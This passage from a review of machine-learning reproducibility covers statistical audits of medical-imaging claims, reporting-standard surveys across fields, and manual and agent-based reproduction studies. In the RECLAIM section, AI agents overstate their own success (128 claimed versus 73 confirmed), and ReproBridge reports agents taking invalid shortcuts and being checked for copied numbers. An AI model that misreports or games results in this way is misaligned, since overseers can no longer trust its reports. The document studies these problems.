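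Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated how often the leading method might have come first by chance. They used a Bayesian method to estimate, from the published results, the probability that the runner-up is really at least as good as the winner, which they call the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the published scores already favour the winner. An ordinary significance test instead measures how surprising the results would be if the two methods were equally good.

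For classification, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the n test images into those that both methods got right, those that only the winner got right, those that only the runner-up got right, and those that both got wrong.
2. Assume a value c for the share that both got right, because papers hardly ever report it.
3. Calculate how many images only the winner got right, n × (winner's accuracy − c), and how many only the runner-up got right, n × (runner-up's accuracy − c).
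4. Treat every combination of true shares as equally plausible beforehand, draw many combinations that are compatible with these counts, and record how often the runner-up does at least as well as the winner.

To choose c, the researchers tested five network designs on 12 medical imaging tasks. The median share of images that two designs both got right was 0.67, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.47 to 0.83.

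This assumption can determine how a paper is judged. In the invented X-ray study, A and B are so accurate that both must be right on at least 70.6% of the images, so c cannot be 0.67. In such cases the researchers move c to the nearest possible value, here 0.706, which means that A and B never fail on the same image. The earlier figures for B's lead were 23%, which assumes this value, and 3%, which assumes a c of 0.83.

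The same thing happens whenever the two accuracies total more than 167%. Using the median value of c then means assuming that the methods share no errors, which is unlikely and raises the probability of a false claim. The researchers repeated the analysis with 0.47 and 0.83 and report that their conclusions held. The broad finding is therefore probably sound, but the exact percentage for classification may be too high.

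Segmentation papers usually report the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's. The probability of a false claim then comes from a t distribution, applied to

lead × √n / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across images, and r is the correlation between those scores. The researchers set r to 0.67, the median among 19 methods in a public segmentation competition, and estimated the standard deviations when papers omitted them. The median segmentation paper had 62 test images and a lead of 0.01. With an illustrative value of 0.20 for both standard deviations, the formula would give 0.48, which corresponds to a false-claim probability of about 31%.

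Most papers reported too little for this calculation, which required a separate test set, its size, and a score for at least two methods. 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers met these requirements.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the researchers could assess | 43 of 126 | 131 of 221 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead over the runner-up | 0.01 in accuracy | 0.01 in Dice score |
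| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |
| Test images needed to support a lead of 0.01 | At least 4,000 | At least 620 |

Segmentation papers do better despite their smaller test sets because each image provides more information. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, whereas a segmentation score summarizes a model's performance on thousands of pixels.

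A probability above 5% means that the evidence for a claim falls short of a common standard, not that the claim is false. The 58% of papers above 30% are more troubling, because the leads they report are only weak evidence that the winning method is better.

The calculation covers only the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of test images. It does not account for differences between seeds, so a team could test on 10,000 images and get a probability close to zero even if its lead came from a lucky training run. It also does not account for leakage, or for repeated testing on the same images until one version wins. If the researchers had been able to include these problems, the evidence for many claims would probably have looked even weaker.

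Christodoulou and colleagues published their code but not their classifications of individual papers, because releasing those could harm the reputations of the papers' authors. Readers can therefore check the formulas but not the classifications. Ahmed and colleagues printed every answer in an appendix, so readers can tell that 29 is the right figure for averaging.

### Why the rates differ

| Field and source | Papers | Who read them | Data | Code | Seeds | Repeated runs or uncertainty |
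|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity, Ahmed and colleagues | 100, from 2015–2021 | Two people per paper | 50% | 30% | 3% set every seed | 29% averaged several runs |
| Defect prediction, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* | 101, from 2019–2023 | Two people per paper | 66% | 19% | Not counted | 39% of 83 gave a spread |
| Heart disease, Ganeshan and Magesh | 69, up to 2025 | Not described | Not counted | 12% (code or model) | 58% fixed and reported a seed | Not counted |
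| COVID-19, Partheniadis and colleagues | 22, from 2020–2023 | One person, with 10% checked | 32% met the item | 32% met the item | Not counted | 0% fully met the item on performance |
| Medical imaging, Christodoulou and colleagues | 347, from 2023 | Two people per paper | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Under half gave any uncertainty; 10–13% tested significance |

The two figures for seeds differ mainly because the heart-disease review and the biodiversity audit used different definitions. If the X-ray team wrote "we set the random seed to 7" and published no code, its paper would pass the first and fail the second. In either case, readers still wouldn't know whether the team had tried other seeds. In Bethard's count for language technology, 24 of the 85 articles used only one seed.

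The last column mixes averaging runs, giving a spread and testing for significance, though a paper can include any one of these without the others. The denominators also differ. The 39% for defect prediction leaves out papers whose authors repeated nothing, and the 32 papers behind that figure are only 32% of the whole sample. A paper with one training run can also avoid being marked down in such a count, because it has no spread to report.

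Rates of data sharing partly reflect where the data come from. Researchers who study software defects mostly reuse a few public collections, so they only need to provide a link. Ecologists often collect their own recordings or images, and hospitals may be unable to release patient records. In both biodiversity and defect prediction, researchers shared code less often than data. The low rates for code are harder to excuse because code raises fewer privacy concerns.

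The figures also depend on which papers are chosen. A search engine's first results may favour well-known work, which could be better documented than average. The COVID-19 review included only studies that had developed a model and tested it internally and externally. Partheniadis and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why their adherence figures are lower than those in earlier reviews. Many of the teams they reviewed also wrote in haste during the first two years of the pandemic.

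Authors tend to rate their own reporting higher than independent readers do, as they did for code at NeurIPS 2019. Percentages from conference checklists are therefore not directly comparable with the figures in the table. Independent readers make the opposite mistake when they miss a detail in a supplement or deep in the code.

### Has reporting improved?

There is little evidence of improvement, and most of it concerns the sharing of materials. Gundersen and Kjensmo found a statistically significant rise over time in only one of their six measures of documentation. The defect-prediction auditors cite a larger study of 789 papers from software engineering's main conference between 2007 and 2017, in which the sharing of data, code and other materials rose, reaching 58.5% by 2017.

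Ahmed and colleagues also see a growing trend towards reporting these details in biodiversity research, but they give the number of papers that meet each criterion per year, not the share. Most of the papers they reviewed date from 2020 and 2021, so the number would have grown even if reporting habits had stayed the same.

The defect-prediction auditors sampled about 20 papers from each year and found no overall improvement in the number of faults per paper between 2019 and 2023. Samples this small could easily miss a modest improvement. If the share of papers with code had risen from 15% to 25%, the auditors would have expected to find code for three papers in the first year and five in the last, and chance often produces a difference of that size.

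No audit here shows that authors have become more likely to report results over several runs. Most of the samples end before 2024, too early to show whether newer guidelines and stricter conference rules have had any effect. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same definitions to a few hundred papers from each year. Ahmed and colleagues are considering using language models to extract the details from papers published since 2022, which would make samples of that size practical. They could check the models' accuracy against the 100 papers they have already coded.

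### Model cards and data cards in papers

None of these audits counts how many papers come with a model card or a data card. Researchers have measured how complete the cards on model-sharing sites are, but those figures don't show how often a study in a field like ecology or cardiology has a card.

The audits do cover some of the information that a card should contain. For example, the 27 questions in the defect-prediction audit include whether the data are identifiable and likely to remain available. A paper can pass on such items without a card, and may fail them all if its card is nearly empty. If auditors add cards to their lists, recording only whether a paper has one would therefore repeat the weakness of the seed counts. It would be more useful to record whether the card gives results for the relevant patient groups, and how many times the authors trained the model.

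## Whether results can be reproduced from what was reported

Reporting standards are based on the assumption that a well-documented study is easier to reproduce. Researchers have tested this by trying to reproduce published results, first by hand and more recently with AI agents. Their attempts mostly support it, but some details matter much more than others.

### Reimplementing 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes his attempts to program the methods of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. He reproduced 162 papers (63.5%).

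He then tested whether 26 features of the papers were related to success.

| Clearly related to success | Not clearly related |
|---|---|
| Number of readings needed to program the method | Year of publication |
| Theoretical or empirical approach | Where the paper appeared |
| Whether the authors answered emails | Whether the authors had released code |
| Whether the paper gave its hyperparameters | Whether the paper named the processor |
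| Difficulty of the algorithm, computing power needed | Length, number of references |
| Type of pseudocode (an outline of the program), topic | Whether there was an appendix |

The numbers of equations and tables per page were also significant at the 5% level, but less convincingly. With 26 tests, about one feature would reach that level by chance. The number of readings had the strongest relation to reproducibility, but this is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings.

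The result on hyperparameters is better evidence for reporting standards. Gundersen and colleagues report that Raff's success rate rose to about 84% when the original authors helped, which suggests that some papers had left out details their authors could still supply. Released code made no clear difference because Raff never used it. All the attempts reflect one person's skills and interests, so the 63.5% is not a rate for the whole field.

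### Working from the authors' code and data

Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce them from the original materials, except for eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the authors. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies with code and data, but only five of the 15 with data alone. If code made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. One study counted as partly reproduced although only one of ten experiments gave consistent results.

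Problems with the data hindered reproduction the most. In five studies, the online dataset did not match the one in the paper, and in four, the paper did not explain how the data had been divided. All attempts to reproduce these studies failed. By contrast, the researchers had at least partial success with all four studies whose code left the random seeds unspecified. This is plausible, since a sound conclusion should hold with other seeds too. But the comparison somewhat understates the effect of missing seeds, because the researchers recorded them only for shared code, and attempts with shared code usually succeeded.

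In October 2026, a *Nature Medicine* paper by Thomas Sounack, Charlotta Lindvall and colleagues reported an AI-assisted review of about 4,000 studies of clinical prediction models. Only 12% of the studies had shared code, and that code was "rarely reproducible", according to OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026), a summary from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. The summary does not explain how the researchers judged reproducibility. They may have run the code and got different numbers, or the repositories may have lacked the files or instructions needed to run it.

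Sounack and Lindvall are also helping to develop a guideline for this gap, TRIPOD-Code. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, by Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, describes how they will produce it. The guideline will cover the repositories that accompany prediction studies, whereas TRIPOD+AI mainly covers the papers.

### RECLAIM: one attempt per paper

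Reproducing a paper by hand can take a working week. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), an AI agent's attempt cost about $12 on average, including computing time. The researchers gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim and fixed in advance how close the agent's result had to be to a target. For one paper, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

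The agent received the paper, its supplement, links to everything the authors had released, the target score and a computing budget. It had to work out the settings, install the software and run the experiment. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then checked the files and logs and graded the attempt from 0 to 10. A grade of at least 8 counted as a reproduction, and copying the number from the paper got a 0. Three people also graded the attempts, and the model's verdicts agreed with theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82).

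| What the authors had released | Papers | Best agent | Average of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 27% | 22% |
| Data only, so the agent had to write the code | 33 | 15% | 10% |

Releasing code seems to help a good deal, but also releasing the trained model made little difference on average. The low rates are partly due to the agents. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The agents also overrated their own work, claiming 128 successes when the grader confirmed 73.

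RECLAIM does little to separate a stable result from a lucky one, because it counts scores of both 9 and 10 as reproductions. An attempt could earn a 10 if it fixed the seed or averaged several runs, and a 9 if it relied on one run without a fixed seed that happened to come close enough.

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. For seven papers, the released model card or settings file had a setting that differed from the paper's. Only 20 of the 100 papers reported a computing time that the researchers could use directly when setting the budgets.

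### ReproBridge: five people first

Before testing any agents, Wang, Meng and colleagues (*ReproBridge*, 2026) measured how much each result normally varies. They took 36 papers with released code from ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, and listed 1,463 scores from the main tables. Five people, each on a separate server with help from coding agents, then tried to reproduce the scores. If a paper did not specify the seeds or the number of repetitions, they had to choose these before seeing any results. If a paper reported an average over several seeds, each person had to repeat the full set of runs and average them.

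The five scores have a mean x̄ and a standard deviation s. A further attempt should then fall in this range about 95% of the time:

x̄ ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

This is a prediction interval, which is wider than a confidence interval for the mean because it also allows for the variation of the new attempt. Wang and colleagues extended it to at least 1% of the mean on each side. For the invented classifier B, whose five runs averaged 85.1% with a standard deviation of 1.04 points, the range is about 82% to 88%. It contains both B's published 85.9% and A's 84.1%, so an outsider could match B's score without confirming that B is better than A. If a paper prescribes a single seed, all five people have to use it, so the range may be narrow even when another seed would change the score.

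The agents attempted only the 1,029 of 1,463 results whose published score fell inside the range. To succeed, an agent had to produce a new score inside the range, and a second AI system checked that it had not copied or substituted a number. With the authors' code, four models from Anthropic and Google succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. If the excluded results counted as failures, the rate would be about 54%.

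For each paper, an agent then prepared a package of repaired code, installation scripts, a launch script for each experiment and a guide to the choices it had made. With these packages, the four models' average success rate rose to 92.6%. Each package cost about $140 in model fees.

Several of the repaired gaps concerned how the authors had calculated a score:

- One paper did not explain how to combine several distances into one number. The agent added them up and got 60, while the average used in the package gave 15.
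- Another paper's score was an average over six criteria and five seeds. The agent used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column of the output, and got 19.7 instead of the published 58.6. With the package, it got 55.7.
- The code for a third paper came with a batch size and learning rate that did not belong to the published model. The package took the right values from an older version of the repository.

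In a smaller test on 12 papers, Wang and colleagues removed one part of the package at a time. Success fell by 5.2 points without the repaired code, 4.5 without the installation scripts, 3.8 without the written guide and 3.1 without the launch scripts.

### Different definitions of success

Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* that projects on automated reproduction each define success differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The definitions used in the studies above differ just as much.

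| Study | What counts as success | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raff | At least 75% of a paper's claims hold | Similar scores and rankings are enough |
| Gundersen and colleagues | The same numbers, or different ones that support the same conclusion | The numbers may vary if the conclusion holds |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | One score within a tolerance fixed in advance | A single run without a fixed seed can pass |
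| Wang and colleagues | One score within the range from five people's attempts | The range widens if those attempts vary more |

Snelleman and colleagues propose dividing every study into hypotheses, experiments and interpretations, then measuring how many of these a new attempt at the study supports. They had a Gemini model do this for 20 papers and asked the first authors to check its work. It captured every hypothesis and experiment at least partly in 75% of the studies, but about 70% of the results were missing or wrong. The common structure is promising, but the model misses or misreports too many results to supply the numbers for scoring yet.

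### Missing information, broken software or an unstable result

The five people's attempts in Wang and colleagues' study give the best available breakdown of what goes wrong when code is public.

| Outcome | Results | Share of 1,463 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score matched, attempts close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Published score matched, attempts far apart | 328 | 22.4% |
| Experiment ran, but the published score did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
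| Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code stopped the experiment | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing needed, or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

In almost a third of the matched results, the attempts were far apart, meaning that the gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeded 10% of the published score. When scores vary this much, a match is weak evidence that someone has repeated the experiment correctly.

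Some software faults give wrong results without stopping the program. One paper's released code labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class, and produced a loss (a measure of error) of 8.90 instead of the published 2.30. Repairing the code reduced the loss to 2.29. Without the repair, a reader might have blamed the difference on the paper's description or an unlucky seed.

Wang and colleagues describe the score from any attempt as

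Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average score of the intended experiment, D is the shift caused by doing something different, and ε is chance variation. A missing learning rate or a bug affects D, while a new seed affects ε. Averaging more runs reduces ε but leaves D unchanged.

An outsider can therefore learn a lot by repeating the experiment with several seeds. If the scores scatter around the published one, chance is enough to explain the difference. If they cluster somewhere else, a missing detail, a bug or an unusually lucky original run is more likely. Reimers and Gurevych saw the second pattern when they ran one program 86 times and never reached its published score. In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent or chance was responsible, because each agent tried each paper only once and no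 person ran the experiments for comparison.

Across the four models, the packages turned 813 failures into successes. AI reviewers attributed about 35% of these to clearer settings and scoring instructions, 23% to repaired code or installation, and 10% to data and other files that had been hard to obtain. In another 27%, the agent had originally taken an invalid shortcut. These shares are estimates from a sample, but they suggest that missing information and broken software are both common.

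Better documentation can't make an unstable result reproducible. If an outsider had the X-ray team's complete code and data and retrained A and B once with new seeds, B would outperform A only about two times in three, judging by the 25 possible pairings of the team's own runs. The other third of attempts would look like failed reproductions even though no code or data was missing.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

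Reproductions take a lot of work and are often hard to publish. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has given them a venue since 2018. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track on an experimental basis. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors could submit reproductions that succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had to accept a paper first, and the organisers then checked mainly that it fitted the track. The papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

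The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on December 10. Most re-examine one earlier paper. Two earlier papers, one on a method for interpreting neural networks and one on a method for making language models fairer, were each studied by separate teams. This is useful because a single team may fail to reproduce a result through its own mistake. The Best Paper Award went to a study that uses AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. One of the two Outstanding Paper Awards went to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical analysis of a method for sampling a language model's output.

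The track's results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field, because participants choose which papers to examine and may favour famous or doubtful ones. The track also covers only a small share of papers. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that even in 2019, researchers submitted only 173 papers to the challenge, while NeurIPS accepted 1,427.

### Checking claims without repeating the study

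Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that conferences that can't enforce reproducibility should at least make results checkable. They examined accepted papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, but this has not made sharing universal.

They propose two checks during peer review. In the first, authors submit the logs their software recorded during training and testing, and reviewers compare them with the paper. In the second, authors submit the model's outputs and the short program that turns them into a score, and a reviewer runs the program. Five experienced reviewers tried the second check. It took them about five minutes with a short program, and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one.

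The X-ray team could probably pass both checks without releasing any images. A file with the correct label and both classifiers' answers for each of the 500 test images would let a reviewer recalculate the reported 84.1% and 85.9%. The reviewer could also count the images on which A and B disagree, a number the paper omits. The second check would also settle some of the questions that agents in ReproBridge couldn't resolve, such as whether to add or average a set of distances.

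But neither check would probably expose the patient overlap between the study's training and test sets. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that logs can't fully prevent leakage and that authors could forge the output files. Reviewers would also see only the runs that authors chose to submit. Keita and Homan's signed records address this weakness by counting every registered run.

A stronger objection is that a conference might accept these checks as a substitute for code. Hicsonmez and colleagues still consider open code, data and models the most reliable option, but their scheme would mark logs and metrics as "unavailable" by default instead of rejecting the paper. The proposal is a sensible minimum for studies with confidential data because it takes little effort and catches honest mistakes. It would be more useful if authors had to submit outputs from every training run, because reviewers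 could then recalculate the spread across seeds as well as the best score. For a classifier like B, each extra run would add only 500 answers to the file.
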